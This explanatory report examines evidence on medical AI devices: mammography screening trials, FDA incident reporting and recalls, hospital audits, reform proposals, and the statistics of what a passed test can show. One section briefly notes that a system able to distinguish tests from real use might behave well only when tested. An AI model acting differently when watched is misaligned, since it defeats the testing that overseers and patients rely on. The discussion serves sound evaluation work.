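Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026.

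| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was designed to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. This is a good result for a method that cuts the reading work by nearly half.

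The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is partly a result of how sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for screening without it. Finding more cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

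AI screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later, or never. Earlier treatment may help women in the first two groups, but women in the last group get unnecessary surgery or radiation. Two years of follow-up can't show how large each group is. Encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

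### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, in Germany, was larger than MASAI and closer to ordinary use, but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to read it with AI software from the German company Vara. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. The software marked some mammograms as clearly normal. If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

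With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection, since the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists tended to use the AI for easier examinations, so Eisemann and colleagues compared similar examinations read by the same pairs of radiologists. The result remained when they varied the method, but a randomized trial would not have needed this correction.

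The alerts, which the software displayed for 2,233 women in the AI group, provide more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of these women, 204 of whom turned out to have cancer. In each of those 204 cases, at least one radiologist had been about to pass the mammogram as normal, although the second radiologist might have caught the cancer.

A possible reason the newer software works better than CADe is that it gives far fewer false alarms. The CADe product in the 2003 reader study marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer, so radiologists had to ignore nearly everything it marked. Vara's alert appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis.

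Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. Radiologists using AI found more low-grade invasive cancers and fewer high-grade ones. PRAIM has not yet shown whether interval cancers fell, so MASAI provides more of the evidence that AI screening helps women.

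Other screening programs have had similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A trial published in March 2026, which compared two ways of reading the same examinations, also found more cancers with AI-based triage. None of these studies can yet show whether the extra detection will reduce deaths from breast cancer, a question raised in a commentary in Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

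The European results may not apply to American hospitals, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading for AI to replace. Earlier evidence on CADe had the same limitation. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial from 2008, concluded that one reader with CADe could be an alternative to two readers. That was a fair finding for countries that used two readers, but it did not show that CADe would improve on one radiologist reading alone.

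Some American radiologists are less impressed with current products. Azadeh Elmi of UC San Diego Health and colleagues surveyed 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging for a paper in the journal *Clinical Imaging*. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that 34.7% of those who used AI said it had reduced recalls, while 59.3% of non-users expected it to. For biopsies, the figures were 9.1% and 36.4%. The survey recorded impressions and did not measure recall rates. Because the users and non-users were different people, it can't show that anyone's expectations were disappointed, but most users did not report fewer recalls or biopsies.

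### When accuracy is enough

Very few cleared devices have been tested in a trial that measured patient outcomes, and some critics want such a trial for every device. The history of computer-aided detection (CADe) and the results of the LungIMPACT trial support their position.

The opposing argument is that a trial of the device is unnecessary if earlier trials have already established how to treat the disease. If those trials showed that a treatment works for patients whose disease an expert detected, it should work just as well when software detects the same patients.

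This is a good argument as long as the software finds the same patients that doctors would. It fits a program that reads eye photographs in a clinic without a specialist, and programs that replace manual measurements. But when software finds disease that doctors miss, the additional patients may have smaller or slower-growing disease than the patients in the treatment trials, so the treatment may help them less. The extra DCIS in PRAIM and the tiny polyps in colonoscopy are examples. The argument also doesn't cover triage software, whose benefit depends on what the hospital does with the time it saves.

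Outcome trials are even less practical for cancer screening than for brain bleeds. Suppose 4 in 1,000 women in a screening program die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need to follow about 370,000 women in each group for ten years to detect that reduction reliably.

Makers should have to test for the specific benefit they claim. A maker that promises less reading work without more missed cancers needs a trial like MASAI, which measured both. A maker that promises earlier treatment or fewer deaths should have to provide evidence of that outcome.

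Trials of the middle steps need not be slow or expensive. LungIMPACT switched a feature on for some days and off for others, took most of its data from existing hospital records and did not need each patient's consent. It collected its X-rays in under 18 months. A hospital group about to install triage software could run a similar trial in the first year of use by switching the alerts on for randomly chosen days and measuring how soon patients are treated.

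## How failures are found after clearance

Most hospitals that use cleared software are not running a trial of it. If the head CT software begins to miss more bleeds, people will find out only if someone reports an incident or checks the software's results against the correct diagnoses for a large group of patients. The FDA's system for monitoring devices on the market relies mainly on incident reports.

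### From a missed bleed to a report

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for reporting problems with medical devices. A maker must tell FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but may choose whether to report malfunctions.

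None of this happens until someone learns that the software was wrong. Suppose a hospital runs triage software on 10,000 head CTs a year, 1,000 of the scans show a bleed, and the software misses 100 of those bleeds. The radiologists, who read every scan, find 95 of the 100. Those patients may have waited longer than they should have, but they get the right diagnosis, and few radiologists would wonder why the software hadn't flagged the scan.

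That leaves five patients whose bleeds both the software and the radiologist missed. Suppose two of them recover without ever knowing, and three come back with worse symptoms and have a second scan. For a miss to be reported, somebody then has to look at the first scan again, see the bleed, discover that the software processed the scan without flagging it, and decide that this contributed to the delay. It is more natural to blame the radiologist, because the product's labeling makes the radiologist responsible for the diagnosis. If one of the three cases leads to a report, FDA hears about 1 miss in 100. If the software missed 200 bleeds instead, FDA might get two reports rather than one, and nobody could tell from one extra report that the software had become worse.

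These numbers are invented, but a real report to FDA followed the same path. In January 2019, a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the error. The mistake was found because the patient's illness pointed directly to the earlier test. A cancer missed on a mammogram may go unnoticed for years, by which time the maker may have replaced the software.

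Some errors show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. Seeing that takes all 100 results, but the reporting system collects incidents one patient at a time. Doctors who find a triage product useless are also likely to ignore it without telling anyone.

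### What FDA's database contains

FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Lin and colleagues searched it for the 691 AI devices in their audit and found 489 reports about 36 of them and none about the other 655. Of the reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death.

This does not show that the 655 devices work well. In a single test in Wisconsin, Aidoc's neck fracture software missed 55 fractures. Radiologists had found all 55, so probably none of the misses had to be reported.

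Babic and colleagues analyzed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Neither is a radiology product, although most devices on FDA's list are. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Its own table does not allow this, since the four largest product types add up to 82%.)

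Users can easily catch a glucose monitor's error by pricking a finger again and getting a different number, which may partly explain the imbalance. Babic and colleagues also suggest that the two companies may be more diligent about reporting, and they warn against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad product. Many of the glucose reports described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the data involved DarioHealth's monitor, but neither report attributed the death to it. A platform for remote heart monitoring had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

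The MAUDE database also doesn't record how often a device is used, so ten reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that underreporting makes it impossible to determine from MAUDE how common any type of event is.

The reports often contain too little information to investigate. In the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, no report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The missing location matters more for AI than for most products because AI's accuracy varies so much from site to site. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They found that 108 were possibly related to the AI and that another 148 did not contain enough information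 to judge.

Part of the problem is that the reporting form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked the agency to add categories for AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients. Babic and colleagues go further, proposing that makers report every three months on changes in how and where customers use their devices, though they concede that the patients can change without the maker knowing. A better form would help with the errors people notice, but the 95 bleeds that radiologists caught in the example would still go unreported.

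### Recalls

In a recall, a maker removes a faulty product or corrects it, often with a software patch. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which they describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

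The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not of devices. Only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The researchers also counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one fault in a component that several scanners share can produce several events. Many AI devices were also new. A device cleared in early 2024 had not reached its third year by November 2024, so any recall it had was an early one. This inflates the share of early recalls and probably makes the comparison with older devices unfair to AI.

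Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI.

They did not adjust for whether the product was a machine or only a program, which could matter a great deal. The scanners on FDA's list have many parts that can break, and a maker can often get a new one cleared with engineering tests and no clinical study. In Ren and colleagues' list of products, makers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with a device, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs.

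An invented example shows how this could create the whole association. In it, makers recall 12% of 200 scanners and 2% of 600 programs, whether or not the products have clinical validation. If 160 of the scanners and 240 of the programs have no validation, makers will recall 24 of the 400 products without it and 12 of the 400 with it. The recall rate is twice as high without validation, even though validation did not change any product's chance of recall.

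Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware. In their raw figures, makers had recalled 7.2% of the devices with no information about a clinical study, nearly three times the 2.6% for those with a reported study. After adjustment, the risk was only 1.39 times as high, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The real link could be stronger, because the statistical method deliberately pulls weak effects toward zero. The model also adjusted for problems that users and makers had reported, and poor testing may lead to recalls through those same problems. The two studies make it plausible that untested devices fail more often, but Lee's figure of 2.8 is probably too high as an estimate of what testing would prevent.

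In Lee's data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. The researchers wonder whether investors push these companies to launch too early. Company size may also explain the difference. Large companies sell more scanners, hear from more customers and employ more people to investigate complaints. A start-up whose software runs in six hospitals could have the same fault and never learn of it.

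Recalls of AI devices seem to have little to do with networks that miss disease. Lin and colleagues give one example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices in their audit. Only one example cites low sensitivity, the kind of failure that hospitals found in their own tests of fracture and bleed software. The others include a low battery, a cracked probe handle, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing and software that could bring up the wrong patient's images. In two cases the device gave false results because of faulty laboratory chemicals. Some devices had many recalls, so there may be a few more low-sensitivity cases that the examples don't cover.

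Many recalled devices also have no adverse event report. In Lin's audit, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had none. Ren's team searched European safety notices as well as MAUDE and found nothing for 22 of 43 recalled devices. The makers presumably discovered many of these faults through their own testing or through complaints that didn't meet the threshold for a report.

### What a hospital can check for itself

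A hospital that uses triage software already has most of what it needs for an audit, because a radiologist writes a report on every scan whether or not the software flags it. The hospital can list the scans on which the report and the software disagree. In the example above, these would be the 95 bleeds that only the radiologists found and, if specificity is 95%, 450 false flags, or about ten scans a week in total. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a radiologist around 45 hours a year for this one product.

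Such an audit would not find the five bleeds that both missed. It also works less well for software that marks findings on the image, because the radiologist sees the marks before writing the report and may have followed them.

At a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would be distinguishable from chance within a month or two. A hospital with 100 bleeds a year would need about a year. The best argument for a registry is that ten small hospitals could pool their cases and detect the fall as quickly as one large hospital. A registry can also show whether a product has become worse everywhere, which points to the software, or at only one site, which points to that site's scanners or patients.

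The American College of Radiology runs two programs for overseeing AI in use. ARCH-AI, which began in 2024, recognizes radiology departments that keep an inventory of their AI, test products locally before use and monitor them afterward. The Assess-AI registry collects the software's results and compares them with radiologists' reports, so that a department can see how it differs from others. Both programs are voluntary, so they will tend to attract departments that already pay attention to how their AI performs.

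The best survey evidence on local testing covers a wider range of software. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, analyzed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. Hospitals with better finances were more likely to have made these checks. Most of the models came from the suppliers of the hospitals' record systems, and many are probably not FDA-regulated devices, so the figures for radiology products may be quite different. A hospital could also answer yes if it had tested a model only once, years earlier.

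Cost is the usual explanation for the gap. The American Hospital Association says that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for continuing measurement, and that many have not adopted AI tools as a result. It argues that vendors must be responsible for the integrity of what they sell. This is partly right, but the hospital, not the vendor, has the later diagnoses that can show whether a tool was right.

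Hospitals also have to decide in advance who has the authority to act when a device fails, as Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, urged at a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that this means deciding who can override the device for one patient, who can suspend it across a department and who can declare it safe to switch back on. An audit that finds a fall in sensitivity is of little use if it is unclear who can make any of these decisions.

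### New monitoring in 2026

ECRI has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, it extended its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Anyone in health care can confidentially report an incident, including one that a clinician caught before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and warns makers and regulators if it identifies a risk. The network also accepts reports on AI that FDA doesn't regulate, such as software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient.

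The network therefore accepts many of the cases that never meet FDA's threshold, but someone has to recognize an error before reporting it. ECRI's own survey suggests this is hard. Of 124 respondents, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who have seen an AI error may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But a reporting network will miss many errors when about a third of respondents in these roles are unsure whether they have seen one.

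FDA has also hired ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices without depending on reports. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) states that a group of US hospitals will contribute 12 months of data from devices in use, and that the results will feed public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If data collection starts after that, the first full year of results will not be available until 2028.

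Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system that works in real time. In November, Schabacker described it more modestly, as help in developing a way to evaluate devices in use, and gave no timetable, value or list of hospitals. Schabacker's description is the safer one to plan around. How useful the dashboards are will depend on whether they name products and on which hospitals join. If most of the hospitals are large academic centers, the results may be of little use for judging how devices perform in a rural emergency department.

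Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US each spent the year shifting oversight of medical AI from the approval process toward real-world use, through conditional authorization and duties to monitor products on the market. Harvey adds that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to collect evidence on their products after sale, and rules that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025 strengthened similar duties there. According to Yesil, British draft guidance from December 2026 would affect what hospitals can buy by limiting five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the National Health Service instead of full adoption.

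In August 2026, FDA also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). No such devices are on its list yet.

### Proposals for reform

Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA can already order a manufacturer to study a device that is on the market. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. The proposals below differ mainly in who would have to do the work instead.

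#### Staged evidence

Under a staged approach, a new product would go first to a limited number of hospitals that monitor it closely, and would spread only if the results were good. The British plan for prostate software is an example. Ren and colleagues favor this kind of controlled introduction if devices with less evidence are found to cause more problems. Lunde wants evidence of lasting benefit to patients before anyone calls a product ready, but does not set out stages.

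This would produce the evidence on patients that clearance leaves out, before most patients are exposed to the product. The main objection is that good results at the first hospitals may not hold at others. If the first ten are teaching hospitals with new scanners, the product would still need testing at the eleventh. Patients elsewhere would also wait longer for products that work.

#### Clearances that lapse

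Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective testing or issue time-limited clearances that would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming data. Makers currently lack a strong reason to collect evidence once a product is on sale, and a time-limited clearance would give them one.

Making clearance lapse unless the maker supplies data on time would be hardest on small companies. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points either way, a maker needs about 400 patients with the disease. A company with dozens of large customers could collect them in weeks, while one whose only customer sees 100 bleeds a year would need four years. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues more broadly that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market. A lapse would also take a product away from hospitals that rely on it,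 even if the product worked well and the maker was only late with the data. FDA would come under pressure to grant extensions.

#### Recurring local validation

In a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine*, Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should stop relying on external validation and instead test each model on their own patients, both before they start using it and regularly afterward. This proposal fits the evidence on site shift and drift best, because hospitals would measure accuracy on the patients they treat and keep measuring it over time.

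One objection to having hospitals repeat these tests is the workload, since a hospital with 20 AI products would have 20 to run. A small hospital would also see too few cases of most diseases to get a clear result. Large academic centers could manage the testing, and many also build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for these in-house models, so that they are neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

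#### Surveillance of suspect devices

Coleman and Pencina, writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favors market-based health policy, would monitor only the devices where it is most likely to help, which are those that can give different outputs for the same input and could seriously harm patients. (Pencina also co-wrote the 2023 article on recurring local validation.) Some of these devices would be retested periodically on the maker's original test data, less and less often if the results stayed stable. For those whose unpredictability is built into the program, data on errors and malfunctions would come from hospitals' electronic records. Hospitals would share the combined results in a voluntary registry.

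Reusing labeled data is a clever way to keep the scheme cheap. But most of the failures in this field involve software that always gives the same answer to the same image, and the scheme would exclude such software however badly it did on a new hospital's images. A test on the original data would also give the original result if only the patients or scanners had changed. Coleman and Pencina do allow for extra tests with hospitals' own data, and their registry could reveal a hospital with unusual results, but only for the devices they had selected.

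#### Existing quality rules

The device industry prefers to keep the current system. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) stresses that FDA's oversight already continues after a device goes on sale. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that when FDA asked for comments on measuring AI performance in use, AdvaMed, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and the endoscope maker Olympus all answered that makers should use their existing quality systems. Under these systems, makers must already gather feedback, investigate complaints and correct faulty products, so a second set of rules for AI could add paperwork without producing more information.

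However, a quality system can act only on the information it receives. If radiologists correct the software's misses without reporting them, the maker has no complaint to investigate. The industry's position would be much stronger if makers committed to collecting a sample of correct diagnoses from customers, which existing rules permit but do not clearly require. FDA has already refused to accept a company's promise of monitoring as a substitute for review before sale.

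#### Two real failures as a test

Two cases allow a rough comparison of the proposals: the mammography machine upgrade in Scotland, which sharply raised the AI's recall rate, and the AI update in Cleveland, which lowered calcium scores.

| Proposal | Scottish upgrade | Cleveland update |
|---|---|---|
| Staged evidence | Caught only if the upgrade came during the trial period | Caught only if each new version began a new trial period |
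| Clearances that lapse | Caught only if the confirming data came from upgraded machines | Caught only if the new version needed its own data |
| Recurring local validation | Caught at the next test | Caught at the next test, if it had a good reference standard |
| Surveillance of suspect devices | Probably missed, because the AI had not changed | Probably caught by rerunning the old test scans |
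| Existing quality rules | Probably caught, because staff would complain about the extra recalls | Probably missed, because a low score looks like good news |

Recurring local validation is the best of these methods for finding failures, but it also requires the most unpaid work from hospitals. Paying hospitals to send their results to a registry would cost far less than Medicare used to pay for CADe, and would give small hospitals a reason to take part.

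## The argument from a passed test to safe behavior

Because failures are hard to find once software is in use, hospitals and regulators rely heavily on tests done beforehand. "The bleed software passed its test, so it will behave acceptably in our emergency department" sounds like a single step, but it depends on six premises:

1. The test measures what matters.
2. The cases in the test resemble those met in use.
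3. There are enough cases to rule out the failure rate that people fear.
4. The system, its users and its setting stay as they were in the test.
5. The system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.
6. Nobody has left out unfavorable results.

If all six are true, the conclusion follows, with confidence limited by the number of cases. If any is false, the product may still be safe, but the test is no longer a good reason to think so.

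### Measuring what matters

A test has to count the failures that people fear, so it needs a reliable way to recognize them. Software engineers use the term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred. For bleed software, the oracle might be a panel of radiologists. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that a failure is different from a judgment about it, since an oracle can miss failures or reject acceptable results.

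Tests of computer-aided detection for mammograms measured the wrong thing. The software marked cancers well on collected cases, but radiologists who used it in practice did not find more cancers.

Testing a substitute for patient benefit is reasonable when earlier research has linked the two, as it has for eye screening. An imperfect way of checking the software's answers can also be good enough. If a panel misses half of the software's failures at random, the true failure rate is twice the measured one, and a tester who knows the panel's miss rate can correct for it. The correction doesn't work if the panel misses a whole class of failures, such as fractures that are invisible on the scans it reads. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

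### Cases like those met in use

Whether test cases resemble real ones depends on how people will use the system. Engineers describe this with an operational profile, an idea that Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, developed at AT&T Bell Labs. The profile lists the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each occurs. The failure rate in use is then a weighted average:

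failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of that kind × failure rate on that kind)

Here is an invented example for the bleed software:

| Kind of bleed | Share missed | Share of bleeds in the emergency department | Share of bleeds among outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fresh | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Small and fresh | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Old | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| All bleeds | | 11.5% missed | 27% missed |

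The software is the same in both places, but it is more than twice as likely to miss a bleed in an outpatient. Emory University tested real bleed-detection software and found a similar weakness, with a sensitivity of only 72% among outpatients.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions were 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second would get correct answers about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 62%.

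Many tests are meant to find faults that engineers can fix, so they don't try to match the operational profile. They are full of hard cases, and the number of faults they uncover is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

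A test with an unrealistic mix of cases can still support a claim about ordinary use if the testers reweight the results. A maker can include far more small bleeds than a hospital would see, measure the miss rate for each kind of bleed accurately, and then weight those rates by the hospital's proportions. The maker must know those proportions, and the test cases of each kind must be typical. Reweighting can't make up for a kind of case that the test left out, and such an omission may be why one fracture product failed to flag a neck with two vertebrae out of line.

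### Enough cases

Suppose the worry is a rare but serious failure, such as software attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan. If the probability of this is p for each scan, and the scans are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

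The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and are tempted to conclude that it doesn't happen.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
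|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a hospital that scans 10,000 heads a year can't use 300 clean cases to rule out 100 failures a year. If the test had a single failure, the maker would need about 470 cases, rather than 300, to support a rate below 1 in 100.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 scans come from 30 patients with ten scans each, and the software tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than 30 independent cases would, and the bound is closer to 1 in 10.

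Aviation engineers faced an extreme form of this problem, because critical systems in airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that, for an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000, and the same holds for any other length of time. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

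In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long NASA would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait was over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing bugs as they were found didn't make the method practical. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one real program, they found that the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

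Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Radiology software is closer to this case, because a computer can run through a year's stored scans in much less than a year. The difficulty is getting 300,000 scans with trustworthy diagnoses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly argued that for software in general, cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) had become more important.

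One good reply is that few products need such low failure rates, because designers can add other protection. UK guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Triage software has a similar safeguard, since a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

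The other reply is that testers usually know something before they start. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they should include this knowledge in the calculation and be "candid" instead of deliberately conservative. If experience with a nearly identical product counts as 700 cases without a failure, 300 new ones lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 3 in 1,000.

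That is sound statistics, but the earlier knowledge needs its own evidence. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must be almost that confident before the test begins. A developer's good record adds less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is 11/12. A one-in-twelve chance of failure is high for a safety-critical product, and even that estimate holds only if the next product resembles the previous ten. FDA therefore had good grounds for refusing to accept Harrison.ai's earlier clearances in place of a review of new products.

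None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people had attributed such a limit to them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### Nothing important has changed

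The mammography machine upgrade in Scotland made this premise false, although the AI software stayed the same. Radiologists' behavior can change too. Once they have learned to trust the AI's flags, they may read unflagged scans less carefully than they did during the test.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to be confident in the repair seems to be another long run without failures. In some large, old programs, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

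However, nobody could update a system if every change canceled all earlier evidence. Most changes are small, and running the old and new versions on the same scans can show whether the earlier results still roughly apply. The practical difficulty is knowing that something has changed. Zhao proposes that each reliability claim name the version and conditions it covers, along with the changes that would require a new assessment. A hospital could list these changes for its bleed-detection software in an afternoon, including the use of a new scanner.

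### The same behavior in a test and in use

This premise is easy to defend for most medical imaging software. A fixed network gives the same image the same score and has no information about whether the image belongs to a study.

Radiologists using the software may read scans differently in a study than on a normal shift. So even if a study measures the software's own performance correctly, its estimate of how well radiologists and the software do together may be wrong.

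The premise that a system will behave the same in real use as in tests needs more support when the system receives information that could distinguish the two, such as file names, dates or written instructions. The premise is then safe only if the system can't distinguish them or doesn't tend to act on the difference. More tests of the same kind can't establish this, because a system that behaved well only during tests would pass those too. Observing the system during real work, as researchers did with Google's mammography system in the UK, provides better evidence.

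### No missing results

Software that fails once in 100 cases has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without a failure. If a company tests 14 equally bad versions and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50%. The report could be entirely accurate, but the 3/n bound would no longer be valid.

Selection can also happen between companies. It probably did in the comparison of eye-screening systems, where most of the invited makers did not take part. Gaps in makers' public summaries also make selection possible.

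Defenders of medical device regulation can fairly answer that FDA's reviewers see much more than the public does and often demand better tests. FDA's guidance on change control plans also restricts repeating a failed test. Registering each test before it starts and reporting every run would give outsiders the same protection.

### Why passing and failing are unequal evidence

Suppose a hospital thinks a product's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 cases or one in 100,000, and tests the product on 300 cases. The product would get through without a failure 74% of the time at the higher rate and 99.7% of the time at the lower rate. A clean result therefore raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 57%. A failure would reduce that probability from 50% to about 1%.

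The difference shrinks as tests get larger. After 5,000 cases without a failure, the hospital could be 99% sure that it had the better product. A passed test is weak evidence mainly when the feared failure is rare compared with the number of cases tested, as serious failures usually are.

The conclusion from a failed test also depends on fewer premises. If the software misses an obvious bleed on an ordinary scan, the hospital knows this can happen, without having to assume that the sample was representative or that nothing will change. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about experiments on methods for making software ultra-reliable: "negative results are possible, but never positive results". Such experiments could show that a model of how the software fails was wrong, but never that it was right at the level of reliability required.

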